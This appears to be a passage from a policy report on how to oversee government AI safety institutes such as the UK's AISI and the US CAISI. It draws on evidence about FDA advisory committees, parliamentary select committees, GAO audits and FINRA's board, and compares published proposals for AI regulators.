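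The weak point is the appointment of the GAO's head, which the president makes with the Senate's approval. In November 2026 Trump chose Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office. A commission of congressional leaders from both parties is supposed to recommend candidates first, but a Senate aide said the nomination had bypassed this process (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*). Ueland told senators "I'm not here as a plant" and promised to scrutinise the administration he had worked for (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *'I'm not here as a plant.'*). A committee has since approved him, but Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, has kept Ueland out of a group vote on many nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*).

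Ueland may be an excellent auditor, but if the Senate confirms him before Democrats take control in January, he can stay until the end of 2041. The choice of auditor matters more when the auditor is hard to dismiss, so the British rule that an opposition MP must agree to the appointment is as important as the ten-year term.

### The case for letting governments choose

There is a reasonable case for letting elected governments pick their own advisers. Voters who change the government normally want different policies, and a committee full of the last government's appointees could obstruct those policies without answering to anyone. Scientific advice also involves judgments about values, such as how much risk is acceptable, and experts have no special authority on those. Roberts made the constitutional version of this argument in *Slaughter*, writing that officials must be removable so that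 they remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people".

This argument is convincing for policy advisers. A prime minister who wants to regulate AI can fairly ask for advisers who know how to write regulations, even if a predecessor preferred people who opposed them. The argument is much less convincing for people who check whether an institute tested a model properly or whether someone altered the report. Winning an election doesn't make a government better able to answer those questions, and the government itself may have wanted the report changed. A committee that does both jobs could be split, with ministers free to replace the policy advisers but not the reviewers.

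Another objection to long protected terms is that expertise in AI dates quickly. A reviewer now finishing a nine-year term would have joined the board in December 2017, six months before OpenAI released its first GPT model. Shorter terms would keep knowledge more current, but they would also let a four-year government fill more of the seats. One compromise is a single four-year term, with dismissal only for misconduct and about a quarter of the seats coming up each year. A new government would eventually choose every member, but for roughly its first two years it would have to work with a majority it had not chosen.

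## Whether advice changes agency decisions

Protecting overseers from dismissal is worthwhile only if their advice sometimes changes what agencies do. Researchers have mostly measured how often agencies agree with their advisers. For the committees that advise the FDA on medical products, the rate is around 80 to 90%. This doesn't show that the advice changed the FDA's decisions, because an agency can agree with its advisers for reasons unrelated to their advice.

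### Agreement and influence

An agency may consult a committee only when it expects support. It may also drop a proposal before the meeting because officials know the members will dislike it, and this influence does not appear in voting records. Or officials and advisers may independently reach the same view from the same evidence, as one would hope when the evidence is clear.

Suppose an agency takes 100 decisions to a committee and ends up agreeing with the majority 80 times. Here are two ways that could happen:

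| | No influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|
| Agency already agreed with the committee | 80 | 40 |
| Agency disagreed at first, then gave way | 0 | 40 |
| Agency disagreed and held firm | 20 | 20 |
| Final agreement | 80 | 80 |

If the advice had no influence, nobody at the agency changed their mind. If it had strong influence, the agency followed it in two-thirds of the cases where it had initially disagreed. Someone who knows only the votes and the final decisions can't tell which happened.

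To tell whether advice changed a decision, a researcher needs to know what the agency would have done without it. Officials could write down a provisional decision before each meeting, and a researcher could later compare it with the final one. This would be easy for an AI institute, which could file its testers' draft conclusions about a model before a committee saw them, then release the draft and final versions once it was safe. The comparison would still miss cases where the testers had softened or hardened the draft because they knew the committee would read it.

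Agencies often refer difficult cases to committees rather than choosing cases at random, so a lower approval rate among referred cases may not be due to the committee's advice. Random referral would solve this problem. If an agency sent a random half of its cases to the committee and approved 60% of those but 80% of the rest, consulting the committee would have changed the outcome for at least one referred case in five.

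Close votes offer an easier test. A product that wins by one vote is probably much like one that loses by one vote, and the majority may have depended on which members were free that day. If the agency approved a much larger share of the narrow winners than of the narrow losers, that would be good evidence that the vote itself mattered.

### How often the FDA follows its committees

The main studies of the FDA are simpler than that. They compare the majority vote with what the agency did next.

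*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 advisory committee meetings on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee, usually declining to approve a product the committee had supported.

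Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, covered 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. They found 88% agreement, and they seem to contradict Zhang about the direction of the disagreements, because in their study the FDA was more often the lenient one. Their figures for new drugs suggest why:

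| Committee's vote | FDA approved within a year | FDA approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced.)

After one year, the FDA had disagreed with the committees 30 times and was the stricter party in 22 of those cases (73%), very close to Zhang's result. By November 2022 it was the stricter party in only five cases out of 25. The share fell because companies had come back with more evidence or a better application and the agency had gone on approving drugs from both groups, not because the FDA's attitude had changed. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) similarly reports from Zhang's data that the FDA later approved 29 of the 48 new products it had turned down despite a favourable vote.

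So whether an agency appears to have followed a committee's advice can depend on how long the researcher tracks its decisions. An approval four years after a negative vote, supported by a new trial, is hardly a rejection of the committee's advice. But Daval and colleagues found that the FDA usually did not reconvene the advisers before such an approval, so those who had found the old evidence too weak had no chance to judge the new evidence.

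Some agreement between votes and decisions would happen by chance. In the last column, committees had supported 71% of the drugs and the FDA had approved 78%, so unrelated votes and decisions would still have matched about 62% of the time. They actually matched 88% of the time, so the votes predict the decisions well. Approval also came sooner after a favourable vote, with a median wait of 74 days, compared with 700 days after an unfavourable one.

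Advisers can predict an agency's decision without influencing it. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the FDA, that they may correctly guess what it was going to do anyway, or that the FDA may organise the committee to favour the result it wants. Their data fit all three explanations.

The FDA's record is worst on safety advice. Zhang's sample included 27 meetings about safety measures, such as adding a warning or withdrawing a product from sale. Zhang told Brennan that after 12 of them, the FDA failed to carry out a recommended measure within a year. Daval found much more agreement, in 23 of 26 cases, but that study allowed more time and left out medical devices. Safety advice is probably the closest to what an AI institute's committee would give, because the committee would often be asking officials to be stricter about a product that people were already using.

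All of these figures also reduce a day of argument to a yes or a no. Zhang pointed out to Brennan that the method misses members who voted one way with obvious hesitation. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* searched almost 15 years of transcripts from the FDA's cancer drug committee for members who said they had struggled with the choice. A reluctant yes with conditions attached might change a drug's label or a company's next trial without affecting the agreement rate.

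### When the FDA asks

An agreement rate also leaves out every decision on which the agency did not ask for advice. The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. According to earlier research that Daval and colleagues cite, committees reviewed more than half of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2010, but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. Agreement stayed high throughout. In principle, an agency could always agree with its advisers by consulting them rarely and only on easy questions.

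The decline has continued. The FDA held 38 meetings of all its committees in 2024 but only 11 in 2025 by 6 November, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen. In *Expertise at Risk*, Rangan (2025) counted 268 advisory committees across the whole health department, which had terminated 79 of them by July 2025.

An agency might ask for advice it doesn't have to take because it lacks knowledge. Lavertu and Weimer (2011) studied the FDA's use of committees with this possibility in mind in *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, and noted how little systematic research there was on whether such advice influences policy. An agency might also want to protect its reputation. The political scientist Susan Moffitt argued in a 2010 article about the FDA that public advice can do this, and she returned to the subject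 in *Deliberate Participation* (2014), a chapter of a book on public committees.

The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended advisory committees to the FDA partly to improve the agency's reputation. *The Benefits of Public Advisory Committees at the FDA*, published in The Regulatory Review, explains that the institute blamed some of the FDA's poor reputation on a perceived lack of openness and thought more public meetings would help.

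The two motives lead agencies to ask for advice at different times. An agency that wants knowledge should ask when it is most uncertain, while one protecting its reputation will also ask when it is fairly confident of support, and may avoid asking when a public defeat is likely. The FDA faced that risk after its vaccine committee declined in 2021 to endorse a third Pfizer Covid dose for the general population. The agency authorised one a few months later without calling the committee back.

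*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, interprets Daval's results as a sign that the FDA uses committees to gain legitimacy and avoids them before controversial reversals. That goes further than the data. Daval and colleagues list other possible reasons for the decline, including internal reviews, the pandemic and the cost of preparing meetings. But the suspicion is hard to dismiss, because the FDA usually gives a broad rationale for not referring a drug. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reported on work by researchers who asked whether the agency had any stable, transparent criteria for referral.

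The rate at which an agency agrees with its advisers is weak evidence of why it agrees, as two FDA panel votes from July 2026 show. One panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids) despite a lack of good evidence for their benefits and safety. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, described the vote as a victory for the agenda of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Six days later, another panel decided that a company had not proved the benefits of its cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). If the FDA followed both panels, a researcher would record two cases of agreement. The peptide case would be very weak evidence that the panel had influenced the agency, because the secretary who oversees the FDA already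 wanted that outcome.

### Aducanumab

The most famous case of rejected advice concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped its two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. With more data, it later reported that a high dose had slightly slowed patients' decline in one trial but not the other.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee on neurological drugs whether the more successful trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. The briefing document, which the FDA had prepared jointly with Biogen, was mostly favourable to the drug, although one of the agency's statisticians dissented. Ten committee members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

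The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021 by a different route, "accelerated approval", which is open to drugs that change a biological marker likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab does remove amyloid plaques from the brain, but officials had told the committee that they were not using amyloid in this way. The agency therefore based its decision on a question it had not asked the members, rather than the one they had clearly answered.

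The consequences came from outside the committee:

- Three of its members resigned within days. One was Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who later co-wrote the Daval study.
- In July the FDA narrowed the group of patients for whom it recommended the drug, and its acting head asked the health department's inspector general to investigate the agency's contacts with Biogen.
- In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, restricted its coverage of the drug to people in clinical trials. Few patients could afford it otherwise.
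- In December 2022 staff of two House committees published a critical report on the approval.
- In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug.

In the Daval study, this would count as one of 25 disagreements, with the same weight as an approval that followed a successful new trial. The committee did not change the FDA's decision, but insurers, journalists and members of Congress could all cite its vote. Medicare had its own doctors and might well have reached the same conclusion without the vote. But if the committee had met in private, the FDA could far more easily have presented the approval as a routine scientific judgment.

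### Select committees and anticipated criticism

Researchers who study parliaments have tried harder to capture the influence that precedes recommendations. Meghan Benton and Meg Russell of University College London studied seven House of Commons select committees from 1997 to 2010 and interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government. They found that the government accepted about 40% of the committees' recommendations and implemented a similar share. It was more willing to make small changes, and implemented about a third of the recommendations that called for significant policy change, according to *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'*, a summary by the study's funder, the Nuffield Foundation.

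A success rate of one third is respectable for committees that can't compel anything, if their recommendations caused the changes. Some committees may have recommended what ministers already planned, since they often take up a subject because the government is working on it. They can also raise their success rate by recommending more modest changes.

Benton and Russell thought the acceptance rate left out much of the committees' effect. Committees also drew attention to neglected subjects, put evidence on the record and helped to settle disputes between departments. Above all, interviewees described a kind of fear that made ministers and officials consider how a decision would look if a committee examined it, and sometimes decide differently.

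The prospect of questions from MPs could matter a great deal for an AI institute. Suppose a developer asks AISI to drop an embarrassing paragraph from a report, and the official in charge refuses because they would not want to explain the deletion to MPs. No committee would hear about the request, so nobody could count the refusal as a success for Parliament. But this depends on the official believing that MPs might ask, and in the autumn of 2026 MPs asked AISI's director mostly about companies and government policy.

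The evidence for fear is weaker than the evidence for acceptance. It comes from people who work with select committees and have some reason to believe the committees matter, and an official would find it hard to tell an interviewer that the department ignores Parliament. The study is also old. Its period ended in 2010, just as MPs began to elect the committees' chairs by secret ballot, and many observers think the committees have become more independent since.

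Fear can also be counterproductive. The Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny* reports that committees and departments too often treated each other as "the enemy", and cites the Ministry of Defence and the Defence Committee as a particularly bad example. A department that feels ambushed may prepare its witnesses to say as little as possible. The relationship probably works best when officials expect hard questions but don't expect honest answers to end their careers.

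### What an implemented recommendation is worth

Auditors publish the most favorable figures on whether their advice is followed. According to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, agencies and Congress had implemented 77% of its past recommendations by the 2025 financial year, against a target of 80%. The rate was 70% a year earlier, but in 2025 GAO began counting recommendations implemented within five years instead of four. At least part of the increase may therefore come from the extra year allowed.

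The rate varies by subject. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* puts it at about 84% for more than 4,000 recommendations on cybersecurity since 2010, and just over half for 484 on the Covid-19 pandemic.

The rate is much lower for the recommendations that GAO considers most urgent and lists separately for each department. The Department of Homeland Security had 39 of these in May 2025 and had implemented five by July 2026, according to HSToday's *GAO*. The State Department implemented six of 13 in about 17 months (GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations*, 2026). These figures aren't directly comparable with the 77%, because the departments had less time and GAO builds the lists only from recommendations that haven't yet been implemented. They do suggest that some of the recommendations that remain open are important.

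The 77% counts major and minor recommendations equally, but by GAO's estimates some save far more money than others. In 2025 GAO credited its work with $62.7 billion in financial benefits, more than half of which came from better fraud controls on pandemic loans and stricter cost estimates for state experiments in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. GAO had been giving advice on those Medicaid experiments since 2002, and the health department changed its policy in 2022. The original advice would presumably have counted as a failure after five years, although it eventually led to one of the largest savings.

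CAISI could implement most of an audit's recommendations with little effect. Suppose GAO recommended that the center write down its testing procedures, keep its drafts, train staff in ethics every year, and publish its findings even when a developer objects. If CAISI did everything except the last, it would have implemented 75% of the recommendations but avoided the only one that a developer was likely to resist.

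Targets make this problem worse. Auditors judged partly on whether agencies implement 80% of their recommendations have a reason to recommend things agencies will agree to, such as plans, strategies and clearer definitions of roles. Several of the inspector general's recommendations on NIST's vulnerability database were of this kind. Plans can be useful, and GAO tracks many nonfinancial benefits, but an agency can write a strategy for clearing a backlog without reducing the backlog.

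GAO made 1,173 new recommendations in the 2026 financial year, down from 1,833 the year before, according to its November 2026 results summary. If auditors dropped easier recommendations first, the implementation rate could fall over the next few years even as the average value of their work rose.

### Conditions that seem to help

Agreement among the advisers is the condition for agencies following advice that has the best statistical support. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to go against a committee whose members were divided. A lopsided vote may persuade officials, or make them nervous about ignoring it. But lopsided votes also tend to occur when the evidence is clear, and the agency would probably have reached the same answer alone in those cases.

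The effect of public voting is harder to isolate, because FDA committees nearly always vote in public and there is no group voting in private to compare them with. The argument for public voting rests on cases like aducanumab, where the vote counts were simple enough for anyone to repeat. The committee also has to be asked the right question. In 2019 the FDA asked its cancer committee whether to delay a decision on selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma, until a further trial had finished. Members voted 8–5 to wait, but the agency approved the drug before the results were available. The question was so specific that nobody could argue the committee had meant something else.

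The evidence for a duty to reply in writing also comes from individual cases. NIST's published reply to VCAT, for example, revealed a refusal that the minutes did not record. The gap between GAO's 77%, where the law requires a reply, and the 40% for select committees, where only convention does, does not isolate the effect of that duty, because GAO can also see the agency's records, asks for different things and follows up for years. A reply at least makes officials give a reason that others can check.

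Advice has to arrive while officials can still use it, though the evidence for this again consists of examples. In *More transparency might bolster trust in FDA advisory committees*, Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, contrasts the agency's handling of Covid vaccines with its less open handling of treatments and tests. The FDA consulted its vaccine committee before any vaccine was up for approval, and then again on each one. The EU's scientific panel on AI seems to have had its first effect by suggesting questions while the AI Office was investigating two developers. The audit of NIST's vulnerability database was less timely, since its findings came two years after users had asked for an investigation.

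Zhang and colleagues found no link between media coverage of an advisory committee meeting and whether the FDA followed the committee's advice. Coverage might still matter in the few cases that become scandals, which a study of averages would probably miss. It might also influence the committee and the agency equally, which would leave their rate of agreement unchanged.

There is more support for the idea that advice works only when a legislature pays attention to it. Benton and Russell's interviews suggest this, and GAO has some clear examples. It recommended that Congress let the Social Security Administration share its full death records with the Treasury, so that the government would stop paying dead people. Congress allowed this for three years, and in the first year the Treasury identified, prevented or recovered $109 million in payment errors. By January 2026 both chambers had passed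 a bill to make the sharing permanent. GAO also reports that Congress put more than 60 instructions "consistent with" GAO's work into the 2026 defence act, but this is weaker evidence because it again shows agreement rather than influence.

Consistent procedures for consulting advisers may be the most important condition for AI institutes. After studying the FDA and comparing its procedures with those of three other agencies, the IBM Center for The Business of Government concluded that good advice depends on consistency in which issues go to a committee, reliable wording of the questions, and enough time for members to deliberate freely. An agency that controls the choice of issues, the wording and the time can usually get the advice it wants without pressuring any member. The ACRS has been better placed than most committees because the law has required that it receive every application for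 a new reactor. An AI institute could achieve something similar by announcing in advance which kinds of test result it would always take to its advisers and how it would word its questions about them.

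## Proposals for independent boards over AI institutes

Hardly anyone has proposed an independent board to oversee an AI institute. Most published plans would enlarge the institute, turn it into a regulator or create a new regulator alongside it. Two plans include a board, but each board would run the organisation and so be responsible for the tests that an outside overseer should examine.

The most likely reason is that the plans were written out of worry about dangerous models, and CAISI seemed too weak to need oversight. Many of the plans would make it much stronger.

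### Two plans for the British institute

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommended that Parliament make AISI an arm's-length body with "operational freedom and limited political control". AISI would develop tests, promote international standards and support outside assessors. It would not become a regulator, because the paper's contributors thought it would then lose companies' trust.

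The paper gives two precedents. Ministers were supposed to make the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent but never did, and the paper argues that this made the Centre less effective. The better model is the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data in England and is independent of the health department by statute. The Guardian can't fine anyone, but health bodies must by law have regard to the Guardian's guidance. The paper doesn't propose a similar duty to take account of AISI's findings.

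The Guardian is also one person, and the paper's chapter on AISI doesn't say whether AISI would have a board or who would choose its head. British arm's-length bodies usually have a board with a chair appointed by ministers, as ARIA does. A board like that would make the testers somewhat more independent of the minister. But its members would want AISI to succeed, which requires access to developers' models.

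ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that AISI license large data centres, some applications, and any training run that uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model. A Scientific Advisory Group would advise the board.

ControlAI calls this regulator independent but places it under the science department that the prime minister has since dissolved. It doesn't say who would appoint the board or whether developers' staff could join it. Those are large omissions for a board that could switch off a company's main product. (The Commons business committee, which wants statutory powers over developers, has also left open who would hold them.)

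### Three plans for CAISI

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes increasing CAISI's funding from about $10 million a year in 2025 to between $67 million and $155 million. The director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could put a warning in the president's daily intelligence briefing. Congress would authorise the center for five years and receive annual reports. In the third year, GAO would assess the center's effectiveness, and the National Academies would study the scientific and technical rigour of its work.

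That study is the closest thing in any of these plans to an outside review of the institute's own tests. Pairing it with a GAO review also makes sense, because GAO's auditors are weaker on technical judgments. But each review happens only once, and both would be over by the fourth year, so neither would catch CAISI if it began softening its reports then.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would make CAISI permanent and have its director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

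A duty to respond publicly to CAISI would improve on current practice. But the blueprint's chapter on CAISI provides for no outside review of the center's work, and it leaves publication to the company with the most to lose from it.

The deadline is also a problem because it makes the testing requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique with the same title. An administration that wanted lighter testing could get it by leaving posts empty, without changing the law. Khan also warns that if an institute keeps revising its standards, whoever has the most technical skill, usually a developer, gets repeated chances to influence them. For binding requirements, Khan points to ordinary rule-making, in which an agency invites public comments and gives reasons for each change. That would be simpler than a board, but it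 would cover only the rules and not the individual tests.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's blueprint from August 2026, has the most detailed safeguards for staff. A federal regulator, with technical help from CAISI, would set minimum standards and examine every developer that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in a year. Private verifiers might later share the work. The blueprint would:

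- restrict moves between developers and the people who examine them, whether those people work for the government or for a verifier
- rotate the examiners
- pass developers' fees to verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs
- cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer

The blueprint does not propose a board, but in its middle phase a government team and a private verifier would both examine a developer in each area of risk, and any marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. If government examiners had softened a finding, a harsher private report would reveal it. However, the developer would choose the private verifier in that phase, so the comparison seems more likely to expose a lenient verifier than a lenient government. GAO would review each part of the system before the law expired after nine years.

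The blueprint models its permanent inspection teams on the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks. But a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks, which is a good argument for the blueprint's rotation rule.

### Bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, with no mention of a Senate vote. The under secretary would license private verifiers, and the very largest developers would have to hire one. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the bill on 23 July.

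The July text has conflict rules, but they apply to the verifiers. Each would report where its money came from, check its staff and leaders for ties to the industry, and lose its licence if a change compromised its independence. Panels of experts would advise the under secretary on granting and revoking licences. (FACA would presumably apply to these panels, so their membership would have to be fairly balanced.)

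According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry, and Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order restricting a model. The summary lists no board, inspector general or conflict-of-interest rule for the under secretary's own office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical LessWrong post, seems fair on this point.

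The developers would choose and pay their verifiers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money if they misjudge a model.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and it now has two rivals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared all three in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models:

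- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities.

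The comparison mentions no outside board over the regulator in any of the three, though a short article could easily leave out an advisory committee or a conflict rule. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes Celeste Maloy, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, praising it for bringing in "an outside set of eyes". This outside scrutiny would be of the companies. The SAFE AI Act would arguably create the greatest need for oversight of the evaluators too, because they would work inside the firms they judged.

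### Demis Hassabis's standards body

The proposal most relevant to boards came from Hassabis, who runs the AI developer Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a new American standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms. The body would test frontier models, which developers would at first share voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive staff and computers.

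Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis doesn't say how many of each, who would choose them or how many seats developers would get, so his proposal would allow developers to hold a majority.

Other technology executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, praised the idea, according to Peers' *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

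Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The White House was considering a similar proposal in July. Hashim and colleagues report that by December the administration had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year, a step that doesn't require a new body.

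### How FINRA's board works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, which fund it mainly through fees. Its board normally has 22 members, called governors, who serve three-year terms, with a limit of two in a row.

| Seats | Number | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Public governors | 11 | The board |
| Industry governors elected by firms | 7 | Small firms choose three, mid-size firms one and large firms three |
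| Other industry governors | 3 | The board |
| Chief executive | 1 | The board |

Industry has 45% of the seats, and the by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm, but someone who left a firm just over a year ago can qualify as a public governor.

The public side's lead is also narrow. If the ten industry governors agree, they need only two more votes for a majority of the full board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change and the board moves away from public priorities without any seat changing category. Because the board itself picks the public governors, a board that had drifted could keep choosing people who suited it.

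The main outside check on FINRA is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, which has to approve most of the important ones and can change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. Firms and brokers can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC. The SEC inspects FINRA and can remove a governor for serious misconduct, but it doesn't appoint the board or approve the budget. Every three years, GAO reviews how well the SEC oversees FINRA.

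Some critics of FINRA think it is too close to the brokers. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm but failed to uncover his fraud, and Madoff had once sat on the predecessor's board. A fully public regulator might have done no better, since the SEC also missed the fraud despite several tips. Other critics think FINRA has too much public power for a private body. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in 2015 that FINRA was no longer really a self-regulator but lacked the accountability of a government agency. For example, the federal Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover it.

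Its defenders reply that brokers pay for the policing of their own industry, that people who have worked in a brokerage firm know where to look, and that the SEC would need thousands more staff to do the same work.

The courts have also limited what a private regulator may decide alone. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't make the final decision to expel a firm. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the market would face the same objection, so a federal agency would probably have to review its refusals and would need its own experts to do so.

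The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, another financial regulator, may be a better model for appointments. It inspects the auditors of listed companies, and the audit industry has no say in who sits on it. The SEC appoints all five full-time members and approves the budget. Only two members may be accountants, and an accountant can chair the board only after at least five years out of practice.

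### FINRA's model applied to AI

FINRA's industry seats work partly because there are so many firms. A small broker and a large bank want different things, and neither can control the board alone. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If they shared ten seats equally, each would have two, and whenever the board discussed one company's model, eight governors would work for its rivals. Those rivals might want a harsh verdict on that model and easy tests for everybody.

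Moving the tests to a private body would also make them harder for existing overseers to examine. The Commerce Department's inspector general would have to subpoena the body's records, and GAO might not see them unless Congress granted access.

Nguyen and colleagues, who include a former chief AI adviser at NIST and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, think the form could work but don't trust the composition of the board to protect it. They would divide the job in three:

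1. Neutral bodies, with no money from AI companies, would define what "safe" and "tested" mean.
2. Industry would pay for shared testing equipment and software.
3. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. Their examples are RAND, for national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, for civil rights.

A single multiyear agreement would cover both developers' funding and the access they provide, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The proposal's weak point is that someone has to find neutral funding, and philanthropists with large stakes in AI companies would not qualify.

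### The designs compared

In the table, a dash means that the plan doesn't address the point.

| Plan | Appointments and seats | Conflict rules | Who sees confidential material | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute | – | – | AISI, which could share some with regulators | AISI's funding and some findings |
| ControlAI | – | – | – | – |
| Federation of American Scientists | – | – | CAISI; GAO through its existing powers | – (annual reports go to Congress) |
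| OpenAI | Director reports to a cabinet-level official | – | CAISI and certified assessors | Findings, published by developers |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | No board | Limits on examiners' job moves; rotation | Regulator and verifiers | Yearly combined report; safety frameworks |
| Hassabis | Some seats for independent experts and open-source AI | – | The new body | – |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Some seats for allied governments and public-interest groups | Rules on evaluators' careers; no industry money for standards | Evaluators, under binding agreements | Unclassified ratings |
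| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary appoints under secretary; no board | Verifiers must be independent of the industry | Verifiers | Redacted audit reports |

None of the eight plans sets the industry's share of board seats or requires the institute to reply to an outside reviewer, although OpenAI would require developers to reply to CAISI. Nearly all the access the plans grant is for testers to see developers' secrets. Only GAO gets a right to see the institute's own drafts, which a reviewer would need to find out whether someone had softened a report.

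### Experts and secrets

A board that reviews an institute needs only a few people who can test frontier models, which weakens the objection that there aren't enough independent experts to fill one. Nguyen and colleagues call such people the scarcest resource. Two or three members who have tested large models could explain a test to the others, and an auditor, a statistician or a lawyer can ask why a paragraph disappeared. Three people would be 2 to 4% of the 80 to 150 technical staff that the Federation of American Scientists estimates an enlarged CAISI would need. The EU found 60 experts for its scientific panel even though it barred developers' current employees.

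Finding board members with enough time is harder. Part-time members who read only a summary just before each meeting won't notice much, so the board would need a few full-time staff of its own.

The objection about secrecy is more serious. A developer that shares models voluntarily could stop if it thought a board would leak. Nguyen and colleagues also expect any body with early access to every developer's models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Each additional person with access makes spying easier.

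A review board would need the test plan, the drafts, the logs and the correspondence with the developer, but not the models themselves. Members could read these documents in the institute's own offices. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A few members with security clearance could read all three and publish only what belonged at the public level. A developer that let the institute attack its model but objected to an outsider reading its emails about the result would need to explain why.

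Leaks can also go to the company under inspection. In 2015 an employee of the accounting oversight board left for the audit firm KPMG and took confidential inspection plans. Others at the board passed on more, so KPMG knew which of its audits the inspectors would examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. At an AI institute, a similar leak would let a developer learn the test questions in advance. A cooling-off period for the board's members and staff would reduce that risk more directly than keeping the board small.

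### Delay and capture

A board may cause delay, depending on when it does its work. If a developer hands over a model 30 days before release and a board needs ten of those days to approve the report, the testers lose a third of their time. Under OpenAI's plan, a slow board could even help a developer, because the developer could release its model as soon as CAISI missed the deadline.

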